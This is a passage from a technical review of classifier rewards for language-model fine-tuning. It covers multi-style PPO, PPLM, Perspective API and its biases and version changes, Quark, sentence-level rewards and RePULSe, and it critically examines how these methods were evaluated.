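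The scale of the rewards is also weak evidence that the program used equation 3 for dynamic weighting, rather than equation 7. Under equation 7, the reward would range from 0 to 1, as the plain softmax average does, but the results look much more like those of the binarised reward. Like the binarised reward, equation 3 jumps from negative to positive at a score of 0.5. Good results would not rule out equation 3, because the evaluation counts only whether a score is above 0.5, and a policy that stays just over the threshold would do well.

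The logit reward gave much better control than softmax but the highest perplexity. The team reports anecdotally that logit runs often became highly repetitive during the search for a good β, as one might expect from a reward with no upper bound. However, the logit model they kept for the comparison was less repetitive than any other.

For text that should be negative and formal, dynamic weighting lost its lead:

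| Reward | Negative | Formal | Both | Perplexity | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 44.55% | 47.80% | 10.85% | 25.85 | 0.228 |
| Calibrated softmax | 43.35% | 53.15% | 13.25% | 26.29 | 0.224 |
| Logits | 45.00% | 59.50% | 16.35% | 62.52 | 0.257 |
| Binarised | 61.90% | 70.75% | 38.90% | 32.34 | 0.281 |
| Dynamic weighting | 69.55% | 60.60% | 37.50% | 35.00 | 0.312 |

The binarised model was slightly better at combining the styles and had lower perplexity and less repetition. Its perplexity is the same to two decimals as in the first table, so one of the values may be a copying error. With 2,000 outputs per model, the standard error of a difference between two of these percentages is about 1.6 points. Dynamic weighting's lead of 3.45 points on negative and informal text is about two standard errors, and the binarised reward's lead of 1.4 points here is less than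 one. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one result per formula.

De Langis and colleagues judged dynamic weighting the best overall and used it for the rest of their experiments. But their results give little reason to prefer it to the binarised reward, which is simpler and clearly defined.

They also asked people to compare outputs for 100 of the prompts. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a completion from the logit model and one from the dynamic model, and chose which had more of the target styles and which sounded more natural, or expressed no preference. The majority votes favoured dynamic weighting on both questions. Agreement between the workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 for style and 0.23 for naturalness (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

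The study supports the finding that the logit reward damages fluency. But nobody compared dynamic weighting with the original Llama 2 or with the binarised reward, its only close competitor.

### PPLM and rare combinations

For comparison, de Langis and colleagues extended PPLM, which steers a model as it generates text, to use several classifiers. Their version sums the classifiers' losses and moves the model's hidden states in the direction that lowers the sum. They also prompted GPT-4 with a one-line instruction to complete the text in the given styles. The table shows how often the output was classified as having both target styles.

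| Target | Llama 2 | PPLM | PPO, dynamic weighting | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, formal | 35.0% | 44.8% | 70.3% | 94.5% |
| Negative, informal | 34.1% | 34.0% | 60.3% | 17.8% |
| Positive, informal | 23.9% | 27.8% | 46.0% | 36.9% |
| Negative, formal | 7.0% | 7.6% | 37.5% | 60.8% |

(For positive and informal text with PPO, the appendix gives 52.0% instead of 46.0%.)

PPLM clearly helped only with positive and formal text. Part of the gap may be due to the implementation. Even when informal text was the only target, PPLM reduced the share of informal outputs from 58.0% to 46.6%. The team acknowledges that further tuning might improve PPLM's results.

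PPLM also gave both classifiers equal weight, while PPO used the reward formula that had done best in earlier tests. With the plain softmax reward, PPO produced 38.5% negative and informal text and 10.85% negative and formal text, only a few points more than PPLM. PPO's large advantage in the table therefore depends on the reward formula as well as on training the model rather than steering it.

Negative and formal is the rarest combination both in Llama 2's own output and in the human texts that the prompts came from. Across the four combinations, the share of successful outputs after training was generally higher for those that were more common in the human texts. De Langis and colleagues conclude that rare combinations are probably harder to learn, because the KL penalty discourages text that the original model rarely writes.

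The odds support a different reading of the figures. Suppose that every text with both styles earned one reward and every other text earned a single lower reward. The optimal-policy formula would then multiply the odds of both styles by a factor that depends only on the reward difference and β. A rare combination would end up less common than the others only because it started out rarer, even if training worked equally well on all of them.

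Training raised the odds of negative and formal text from 0.075 to 0.60, a factor of 8. The factor was 4.4 for positive and formal text and about 3 for each of the informal combinations. By this measure, the rarest combination improved the most. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and some may have moved further from the original than others. Still, the rare combination's weak result seems to come from its low starting point rather than from being unusually hard to train. The team proposes remedies such as first fine-tuning the model on examples of the rare combination or rewarding it for exploring, and both would address the low starting point.

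The sentiment classifier may account for some of the rarity. It has no neutral class, and it labelled five in six of Llama 2's formal outputs as positive. It gave a positive score of 0.72 to a sample completion that mainly lists the number of orchid species. Success rates for negative and formal text, and for positive and informal text, were also much lower on Wikipedia prompts than on the others, probably because hostile or chatty text rarely fits an encyclopaedia article about a subject such as a park.

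### Adding irony, neutrality or toxicity

The team then trained four models, each for three styles at once. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the corresponding two-style model, which had no reward for the third style, followed by the figure for the three-style model.

| Target | Third style | Sentiment | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, formal, ironic | 57.10% → 66.55% | 85.45% → 85.45% | 75.85% → 77.75% |
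| Positive, formal, neutral emotion | 27.95% → 46.65% | 85.45% → 68.65% | 75.85% → 56.20% |
| Negative, informal, toxic | 6.80% → 18.65% | 65.90% → 57.75% | 76.70% → 67.90% |
| Negative, informal, neutral emotion | 44.40% → 52.65% | 65.90% → 55.55% | 76.70% → 73.70% |

(In the second row, the paper's appendix appears to swap the reference figures for sentiment and formality, and the table here puts them in the right order.)

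The irony classifier seems to label too many outputs as ironic. It gave that label to 57.1% of the positive and formal outputs even though irony had not been rewarded. It is very unlikely that more than half of them were ironic, especially as a quarter of the prompts came from Wikipedia. Irony may therefore not be the most successful addition, though it looks that way because the other two styles did not suffer.

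The classifier's test results make this figure even harder to believe. The UCDCC entry in the irony competition, which had the same macro F1 as this classifier (0.78), recognised 67% of ironic tweets and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. With those error rates, a classifier would flag 57.1% of texts only if about 82% of them were ironic. The classifier used to train Llama 2 may have a different mix of errors, but it was probably flagging a much larger share of non-ironic text here than it had on the test tweets.

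The classifier's training data may explain this. Most of its ironic tweets use cheerful words about something unpleasant, so the classifier may have learned to treat cheerful or polite language itself as a sign of irony. One sample from the three-style model, which could be sarcastic, responds to a frustrated airline customer with "I'd be irate too. Thank you for your assistance!" Another is plain self-help advice about finding one's passion. A reward for positive text might therefore raise the irony score by itself, and the further 9 points from the irony reward may not reflect any real irony. Scoring ordinary Wikipedia articles and sincere thank-you notes with the classifier would be an easy test.

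Neutral emotion conflicts more clearly with the other targets. In the emotion data, text that expresses gratitude or admiration is not neutral, so a policy can score higher on the emotion classifier by writing less positive text. The fall in positive outputs from 85% to 69% is consistent with this.

The toxic model's result is more surprising, because insults are usually both negative and informal, so the three rewards might be expected to reinforce each other. Dynamic weighting may explain it. If a text scores 0.6 for negativity, 0.7 for informality and 0.05 for toxicity, the toxicity classifier gets 58% of the weight. Toxic text was rare at the start, so most of the weight may have gone to a score that seldom rose, leaving the model less incentive to maintain negativity and informality.

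### The reward classifiers as judges

All these percentages come from the classifiers that supplied the rewards, so text that exploits a classifier's mistakes counts as a success. The team also used these scores to choose between reward formulas, which favours formulas that produce whatever the classifiers accept.

Some of the successes in the appendix's random sample of outputs are doubtful. Two models, one trained to be positive and informal and the other negative and informal, completed a prompt about an orchid necklace. Both outputs describe orchids as a favourite flower and praise them. The classifier gave the first model's text a positive score of 0.53 and the second model's text a negative score of 0.52. Both texts also scored above 0.5 for informality, so almost identical praise of orchids counts as a success for opposite sentiment targets.

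The negative and formal model seems to follow a formula, since all five of its samples contain a contracted negative such as "don't" or "aren't", compared with two of the fifteen from the other trained models. One sample describes a film as "terrible" and adds "I don't get the hype at all!" The classifier gave it 0.67 for formality, though few readers would call it formal. If this sample is typical, some of the rise from 7.0% to 37.5% consists of blunt complaints in standard spelling. Having people rate these outputs for each style separately, without comparing them to another model's, would show how much.

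GPT-4's results suggest that the classifier also errs in the other direction, by failing to label casual text as informal. When GPT-4 was asked for negative and informal text, the classifier labelled 92.9% of its completions negative but only 18.8% informal, compared with 58% informal for the original Llama 2 without any instruction. As with GPT-3.5 in Liu and May's study, the reason may be that GPT-4 kept standard capitals and punctuation. One could test this by putting GPT-4's completions into lower case, removing some punctuation and scoring them again. If many more were then labelled informal, the original wording was already casual enough.

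This makes the comparison between prompting and training hard to interpret for informal text. For formal text, prompted GPT-4 scored well above the fine-tuned Llama 2 with both positive and negative sentiment, even though the scores came from the same classifier that had provided Llama 2's training reward. GPT-4 is a much more capable model, so its lead does not show that prompting Llama 2 would have worked better than training it.

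### Effects on other styles and on facts

Training also changed styles that had no reward. According to the emotion classifier, the positive and formal model expressed more joy than the positive and informal one, and the negative and formal model expressed more anger than the negative and informal one. The contracted negatives may explain part of the difference in anger, because the emotion data strongly associates "don't" with disapproval, which the seven-class scheme usually counts as anger. The joy and anger scores may therefore have risen partly because the models used certain words more often, without a similar change in how readers would perceive the text.

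The models' outputs also differed in their factual claims. For a prompt about an Alan Thomas born on the 7th of an unspecified month, the original Llama 2's output described an Australian rules footballer born in 1951. The positive and formal model's output described a British composer born in 1953, and the negative and formal model's a Scottish footballer born in 1943. The informal models' outputs described an English footballer and a British actor. For a prompt about the city of Dwight, the original model's output placed it in Illinois, and the fine-tuned models' outputs placed it in Illinois, Michigan or Iowa.

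None of the rewards measures truth, so only the KL penalty discourages a policy from changing a birthplace. De Langis and colleagues warn against relying on such models for factual claims, but their examples do not show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning. They compare each model's output with a single completion from the original Llama 2, which may itself be wrong. Random sampling can also make a language model give an obscure person a different birth year on each run. To isolate the effect of the style reward, one would have to sample the original model several times for each prompt, check all the claims against a reliable source, and see whether the fine-tuned models make more errors.

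## Perspective API as a toxicity reward

De Langis and colleagues trained their own toxicity classifier, but for most of the past decade researchers usually got toxicity scores from Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Researchers later used it to measure how often language models write toxic text, and some used it as a reward. Jigsaw will close the service at the end of December 2026, which will end its use in training.

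### What the service returns

Perspective API scores a text between 0 and 1 on each requested attribute, such as toxicity, insult, threat or profanity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". The score reflects the classifier's confidence, not the severity of the text, so a mild but obvious insult can score higher than a vicious but subtle one. A reward of 1 minus the score increases as much when the score drops from 0.3 to 0.1 as when it drops from 0.9 to 0.7, even if the text was already harmless at 0.3.

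Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or criticised the service. They found that its training labels did not match its definition. Annotators could mark a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, but the definition requires both. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 to 90 words, a limit that the official documentation does not mention. A policy trained on its scores could write anything after that point without affecting the reward.

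They also object that the scores are uncalibrated. Jigsaw normalised them against a set of comments of which half were toxic, whereas toxic texts are usually a small minority. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in the balanced set. If only 10% of the texts are toxic and the classifier otherwise behaves the same way, the same score means a 50% chance. If 1% are toxic, it means about 8%.

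Perspective was free, covered 18 languages and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. At that speed, scoring the two million samples in one of Ziegler's runs would take about 56 hours sequentially, and less with parallel requests. Jigsaw published model cards (short descriptions of a model's intended use and test results), advice on thresholds and evidence of the classifier's biases. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this openness is one reason its faults are so well known. They also cite an evaluation on real-world posts in which Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models did, but still performed poorly.

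### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the toxicity score to build *RealToxicityPrompts*, which became the standard test of toxic output. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves, about 12 tokens long on average, became the prompts. The 21,744 prompts that Perspective scored above 0.5 count as toxic.

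A language model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores each one for toxicity. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%.

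Because both measures depend on the highest-scoring of 25 continuations, they magnify the classifier's rare mistakes. If a model never wrote anything toxic but Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of its continuations, the toxicity probability would still be about 22% (1 − 0.99^25).

Three of the researchers judged 100 human-written texts and 100 GPT-2 texts. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human texts and 80% of GPT-2's. The difference could be due to chance with such small samples, but one would expect a classifier trained on people's comments to do worse on GPT-2's texts.

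### Quark: sorting texts by their scores

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective to make GPT-2 large less toxic. The reward was 1 minus the toxicity score, and the training prompts were 85,000 of those in RealToxicityPrompts. Quark replaces PPO's advantages and clipping with a simpler loop:

1. The policy writes a continuation for every prompt. Perspective scores it, and the program adds it to a pool.
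2. The program sorts the pool by reward and divides it into five equal groups. Each group has its own marker, a special token that stands for its level of reward.
3. The program puts the marker in front of each text and trains the policy to predict the text, with a KL penalty.
4. For the next round, the program puts the marker of the best group in front of every prompt and has the policy write new continuations.

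The policy learns to write at all five levels of toxicity, and after training it is given the best group's marker so that it writes at the least toxic level. Like DPO, Quark uses only the order of the scores, so poor calibration does no harm as long as the order is right. However, Quark ranks continuations of different prompts against one another, whereas GRPO compares only continuations of the same prompt. A reasonable answer to a provocative prompt may therefore end up in a worse group than a dull answer to an innocuous one.

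The table gives results for 10,000 non-toxic test prompts. DExperts steers GPT-2 with two additional models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. Diversity is the number of distinct word pairs divided by the length of the text.

| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.58 | 0.86 |
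| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |

Both methods that trained on the reward cut toxicity far more than the steering methods did, and lost much less fluency. The improvement carried over to prompts for short stories, where Quark lowered the toxicity probability from 61.0% to 1.8%. But Lu and colleagues copied the first three rows from an earlier paper, and Jigsaw may have updated Perspective in the meantime, so only the PPO and Quark results are clearly comparable.

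Human raters compared pairs of texts and confirmed part of this result. They judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with PPO, they judged each less toxic in 12% of comparisons, so they did not notice Quark's small lead on Perspective. On the story prompts, they judged Quark less toxic than PPO in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%.

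The researchers also tried training only on the best group of texts. Average maximum toxicity on the validation prompts fell from 0.194 to 0.115, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The policy had narrowed to a small range of safe texts, much as in distribution collapse. Removing the KL penalty did far less damage, raising perplexity only to 13.3. Learning to predict texts from all five groups probably has much of the same effect as the penalty, since most of those texts are ordinary output from the policy.

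Quark also worked for sentiment. With a DistilBERT classifier trained on SST-2 as the reward, it continued negative prompts positively 46.6% of the time, while GPT-2 never did. Raters found its text more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of comparisons and less positive in 4%. This result was much clearer than the one for toxicity, partly because most of GPT-2's individual continuations are not toxic, which leaves raters little difference to notice.

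### A reward after every sentence

PPO normally gives a text one classifier score, at the last token. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared this with a reward after each sentence, again using GPT-2 large and Perspective. If P(1…j) is the toxicity score of the first j sentences together, the reward for sentence j is

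P(1…j−1) − P(1…j)

Suppose a text has three sentences and scores 0.05 after the first, 0.60 after the second and 0.45 after the third. Counting the empty text as 0, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.15. The second sentence gets the largest penalty. The third gets a positive reward for diluting the insult in the second, even though the insult is still there.

The three rewards add up to −0.45 because the intermediate scores cancel. The usual reward for the whole text would be 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The two totals always differ by 1, so if training does not discount later rewards, both versions have the same optimal policy. The sentence rewards only make it easier to learn which part of a text caused a bad score.

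| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 | 0.932 |
| PPO, one reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

These toxicity figures are not comparable with Quark's, because each is the maximum of 4 continuations instead of 25. In the table, sentence rewards reduced toxicity more, with almost no loss of fluency. The size of this gain is a little surprising, since the texts were at most 48 tokens long and could seldom have contained more than a few sentences. Toxicity also fell much faster during training with sentence rewards, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

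This method requires one call to Perspective per sentence. The 501-character limit would also be a problem for long texts, because once a text passed it, the score would stop changing and every further sentence would receive a reward of zero.

Wu and colleagues used human evaluation in a separate question-answering experiment but not in this one, so they measured toxicity only with Perspective. They also gave Perspective only the continuation, not the prompt. If the prompt is "Poor people don't deserve to live" and the policy adds "in nice houses", the continuation looks harmless on its own.

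### Where people and the score disagree

That example comes from the rating instructions in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind study. The study is the most detailed evidence of what a very low toxicity score means, though it did not use Perspective as a reward. The researchers trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then retrained it from scratch after removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They also tried PPLM, and a filter that drew up to four continuations and kept one that a separate classifier classified as harmless. Combining the methods cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%.

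At least three people then rated each of about 300 continuations per setting. On average, they agreed with Perspective about which models were more toxic, so the score is useful for broad comparisons. But they judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and this gap widened with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives.

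We would expect this from the earlier calculation. Detoxification removes toxic texts but leaves many of the harmless ones that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of toxicity even if the classifier has not changed. When the score is used as a reward, these errors therefore matter most late in training. Once the policy has stopped writing real insults, it can learn little more from the score than to avoid harmless texts that the classifier scores as toxic.

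Perspective may have raised some of those false alarms by reacting to fragments of words. The study prints seven high-scoring texts from a heavily filtered model, including a description of an ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95). Five of the seven contain the letters of an ethnic slur inside a harmless word: "spiciness" twice, "spiciest", "spiccato" and "spiculatus". A policy trained on this version of Perspective might have learned to avoid such words.

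Others involve identity terms. In the unfiltered model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the continuations that scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all continuations. After the strictest filtering of the training data, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 of them and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

### Text by and about minorities

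Jigsaw found this problem early. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that initial classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The public service made similar mistakes. Fortune (2017) relayed a report that it scored "I am a gay black woman" at 87%.

The cause was in the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. To fix this, Jigsaw added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such words harmlessly, choosing them so that the share of toxic examples for each word matched the rest of the data at every text length. The team then tested the classifier on sentences made from templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate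 all [identity]". The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on these sentences and barely changed on ordinary comments (0.960 to 0.959). Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the choice of words mattered.

That is a modest gain on very simple sentences. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) followed with finer measures of bias and a large test set of real comments. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman confirmed in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that the team had also added harmless examples of identity terms to Perspective. She warned that removing too much "toxic" training data can leave a language model unable to discuss certain identities. The DeepMind results suggest that adding harmless examples had not solved the problem by 2021.

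In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium and measured the harm to the model by its perplexity on harmless tweets. They used tweets in African-American English, equivalents in what the study calls White-Aligned English, and tweets that mentioned minority identities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. The researchers also varied the strength of another method, GeDi. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on White-Aligned English without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the highest strength.

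Crowd workers also compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. Detoxification generally lowered the quality of the writing, especially when the prompt was in African-American English. The detoxified models tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labels, because annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for rudeness, and to the many toxic comments that target minorities. Classifiers therefore learn to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. The four methods were trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for a competition, and Perspective was used only to sort the test tweets, so the study does not measure the effect of a Perspective reward. A reward with the same biases would probably push a policy in the same direction, though a KL penalty might limit the damage. Lu and colleagues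 acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases, but neither they nor Wu's team report testing how well their trained models handle dialect or identity terms.

The same bias can distort the evaluation. Welbl and colleagues prompted their unfiltered model with tweets in both dialects. According to Perspective, the toxicity probability was 72% for African-American English and 59% for White-Aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations almost identical average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. The raters scored only 100 texts per group, but a gap as large as Perspective's would probably have shown up.

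### Rescoring the same texts

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it, and users could not choose an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the text of the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences that Gehman's team had placed in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 still scored that high.

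The largest score changes look like corrections. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the largest increases were for prompts with obscenities in unusual spellings or compounds. The newer classifier was probably better, but its scores were not comparable with the old ones.

Many researchers still compared Perspective API scores collected at different times. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, added language models over several months and scored each one's output when it was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models together, the share of toxic output changed for 13 of them, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. The models' results were so close together that small changes could reorder them. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic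 output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

The shift was larger for UDDIA, a detoxification method whose average maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, although the texts had not changed. This drop of nearly 10 points is more than four times Quark's lead over PPO. Researchers who compared a new method with published figures for old ones could easily have mistaken the effect of a Perspective update for an improvement in detoxification.

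Rescoring only the outputs creates another error. Many prompts that the old version scored as toxic were mild by the new standard, and keeping them in the toxic group makes a model's responses to toxic prompts look less toxic than they are. The paper therefore recommends rescoring everything at once and publishing the date.

Updates to the API are an even bigger problem for training. Lu and colleagues sent their requests between January and May 2022 and could report only that the scores came from the version running at the time. If Jigsaw changed the classifier during those months, some runs had a different reward from others. A team using a downloaded classifier can avoid this by keeping the same file for every run.

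### One classifier in every role

Of the 223 papers in the 2026 review that used Perspective in their own research, 29 filtered training data with it and 61 evaluated language models with it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using Perspective for both purposes made the field's evidence circular. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, filtering removes that text from the training data, and the resulting model writes less of it. Perspective then gives the model a better toxicity score, even though the removed text was harmless.

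Using Perspective as a reward makes the evaluation more circular. The Quark experiment used Perspective's scores to set the mix of training prompts, identify non-toxic test prompts, reward the model and evaluate the result. The human comparisons were the only outside check. They support the claim that Quark made GPT-2 less toxic, but they covered overall toxicity, topic and fluency, so they would not reveal that a model had stopped mentioning certain groups.

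As with formality, using a separate classifier only partly solves the problem if it was trained on the same kind of labels. DeepMind's researchers avoided using Perspective both to filter outputs and to evaluate them, but they filtered with a classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw had helped to label.

### After 31 December 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective API will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February and will not help users move to another tool. It says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate toxicity service.

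Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the Quark or sentence-reward experiments with the original reward, because both need scores for new text that the policy generates during training. Researchers will also be unable to evaluate new models on RealToxicityPrompts on the original scale, or check a published score by resubmitting the text. Exact repetition was already impossible for any study that used a version Jigsaw had replaced.

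Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, some of which may no longer be online. Researchers could use it to compare other classifiers with Perspective or to train a classifier that imitates it, though the imitation would reproduce one late version of Perspective and add its own errors. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the old models and the instructions given to annotators. Without those models, downloadable classifiers can still provide rewards for new training runs, but their scores will not be directly comparable with published results based on Perspective.

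## Open toxicity classifiers and probes as rewards

Unlike Perspective API, a downloaded toxicity classifier stays the same from run to run, returns raw logits and has no request quota. These advantages help with training, but they don't make the classifier more accurate. They also make it very easy to use the same classifier both as the reward and to evaluate the result.

### Hugging Face's detoxification example

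Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* is a worked example for the TRL library. Its reward comes from *LFTW R4 Target*, a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier with 125 million parameters that Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2021) released. Hugging Face tried three rewards: the softmax score for the "neutral" class, the log of the toxicity score and the raw logit for "neutral". Training went most smoothly with the logit, probably because the models rarely wrote anything toxic. Even the most toxic of four small models had a mean toxicity score of only 0.02 in an initial test, so the softmax score would have been close to 1 for nearly every continuation.

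To get more toxic text to learn from, they used only prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective had scored above 0.3. The dataset includes those scores, so this step will still work after Perspective closes. They cut the prompts to 10–15 tokens as a compromise, because longer prompts produced more toxic text.

They then tested the models on 400 toxic comments from a different dataset, letting each model add 30 tokens. The last column shows each reduction divided by its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations as if all the samples were independent.

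| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Reduction in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.9 |

The result for GPT-J, the largest model, could easily be due to chance. Hugging Face suggests using larger batches and training more of GPT-J's layers, some of which had stayed frozen to save memory. The larger models were hard to train and collapsed if the learning rate was too high.

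These scores come from a standard toxicity metric. According to Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, the metric's default classifier is the same RoBERTa model that supplied the reward. The example does not mention choosing another, so the evaluation was almost certainly not independent of the reward.

The card also defines hate as only abuse aimed at characteristics such as religion or gender. But the card's example, "he is a douchebag", scores 0.86 while insulting one man and mentioning no group. The classifier evidently responds to rude words as well as to hatred of groups, so a policy might raise its reward by swearing less while remaining just as hostile to minorities.

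Hugging Face acknowledges that toxicity classifiers are biased and that detoxification can make a model's output less varied. It recommends checking fairness and diversity before using such models, but reports no checks of its own. As of September 2026, Hugging Face's *Examples* did not list the detoxification example, and its *PPO Trainer* places PPO in the library's experimental section. Researchers still use detoxification to test training methods. For instance, *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out harmful training samples gave better results than standard PPO in a toxicity experiment.

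### Bad outputs that training stops sampling

A chatbot that answers a billion questions will make a one-in-a-million mistake about a thousand times. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at removing such rare mistakes. It directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the policy writes that text. If one continuation in 10,000 is abusive and the program samples 500 per step, an abusive one appears about once in 20 steps, and less often as training reduces abuse. Between these samples, the probability of abuse can fall only indirectly, as other texts become more likely or the model generalises from similar cases.

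Their method, RePULSe, adds a second language model that learns to write low-scoring text. Its target is the distribution

t(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(−k r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where π is the current policy, r is the reward and k is a positive number. This is the optimal-policy formula with the sign of the reward reversed and the current policy in place of the reference model. A text is likely under t if it scores badly and the policy might still write it. Each training step works as follows:

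1. The second model writes several continuations of each prompt. The program weights each one by its probability under t divided by its probability under the second model, and scales the weights to add up to 1.
2. The program uses these weighted continuations to move the second model closer to t.
3. The policy writes its own continuations and receives an ordinary reinforcement-learning update. In the same step, the program lowers the policy's log probability of the second model's continuations, in proportion to their weights and a coefficient α.

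The value of k determines how much a text's score matters compared with its probability. Suppose the second model is equally likely to write two insults. The first has a reward of −2 and a probability of one in 1,000 under the policy, while the second has a reward of −3 and a probability of one in a million. The first insult gets 99.7% of the weight when k is 1, but the second gets 96% when k is 10. Zhao and colleagues generally found that values between 5 and 30 worked best.

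They lower the probability of all the second model's texts because an ordinary reinforcement-learning update on these texts had failed. That update compared each text's reward with the group's average. Since nearly all the texts were bad, it made the least bad ones more probable, and the policy learned to write them.

Zhao and colleagues tested a small model, DistilGPT2, with the "non-toxic" logit of a downloadable toxicity classifier as the reward. They used one prompt, "This man is a", and let the model add at most two tokens. They counted an output as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of a bad one by going through all of the roughly 50,000 possible first tokens.

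PPO and a simpler reinforcement-learning method reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with almost the same average reward. This supports the argument about sampling, and the evaluation was independent because the reward did not use the word list.

But the word list is a narrow test. It would accept "This man is a rapist", and it could not detect that the policy had stopped writing sentences. By the end of training, typical outputs were "member member" and "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the classifier and the lack of a KL penalty. With a strong KL penalty, the policy wrote phrases such as "good man" and "college professor". RePULSe still offered a better trade-off than ordinary training with an extra penalty for low-scoring text. Weaker KL penalties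 gave much the same results as no KL penalty.

The KL penalty makes some trade-off unavoidable. Under the optimal-policy formula, any text that the reference model might write keeps some probability, however low its reward. Making a bad text less likely than it is under this formula must reduce the average penalised reward.

RePULSe could also make a classifier's false alarms more harmful. The second model learns to write whatever the classifier scores lowest, whether or not it is toxic. If the classifier gives low scores to text containing the word "gay", the second model may learn to write harmless sentences containing it, and training will then suppress them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would suppress such sentences only when the policy wrote them itself. Zhao and colleagues did not test for this. A simple check would be to have people read the second model's output from late in training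 and count how much of it is harmless.

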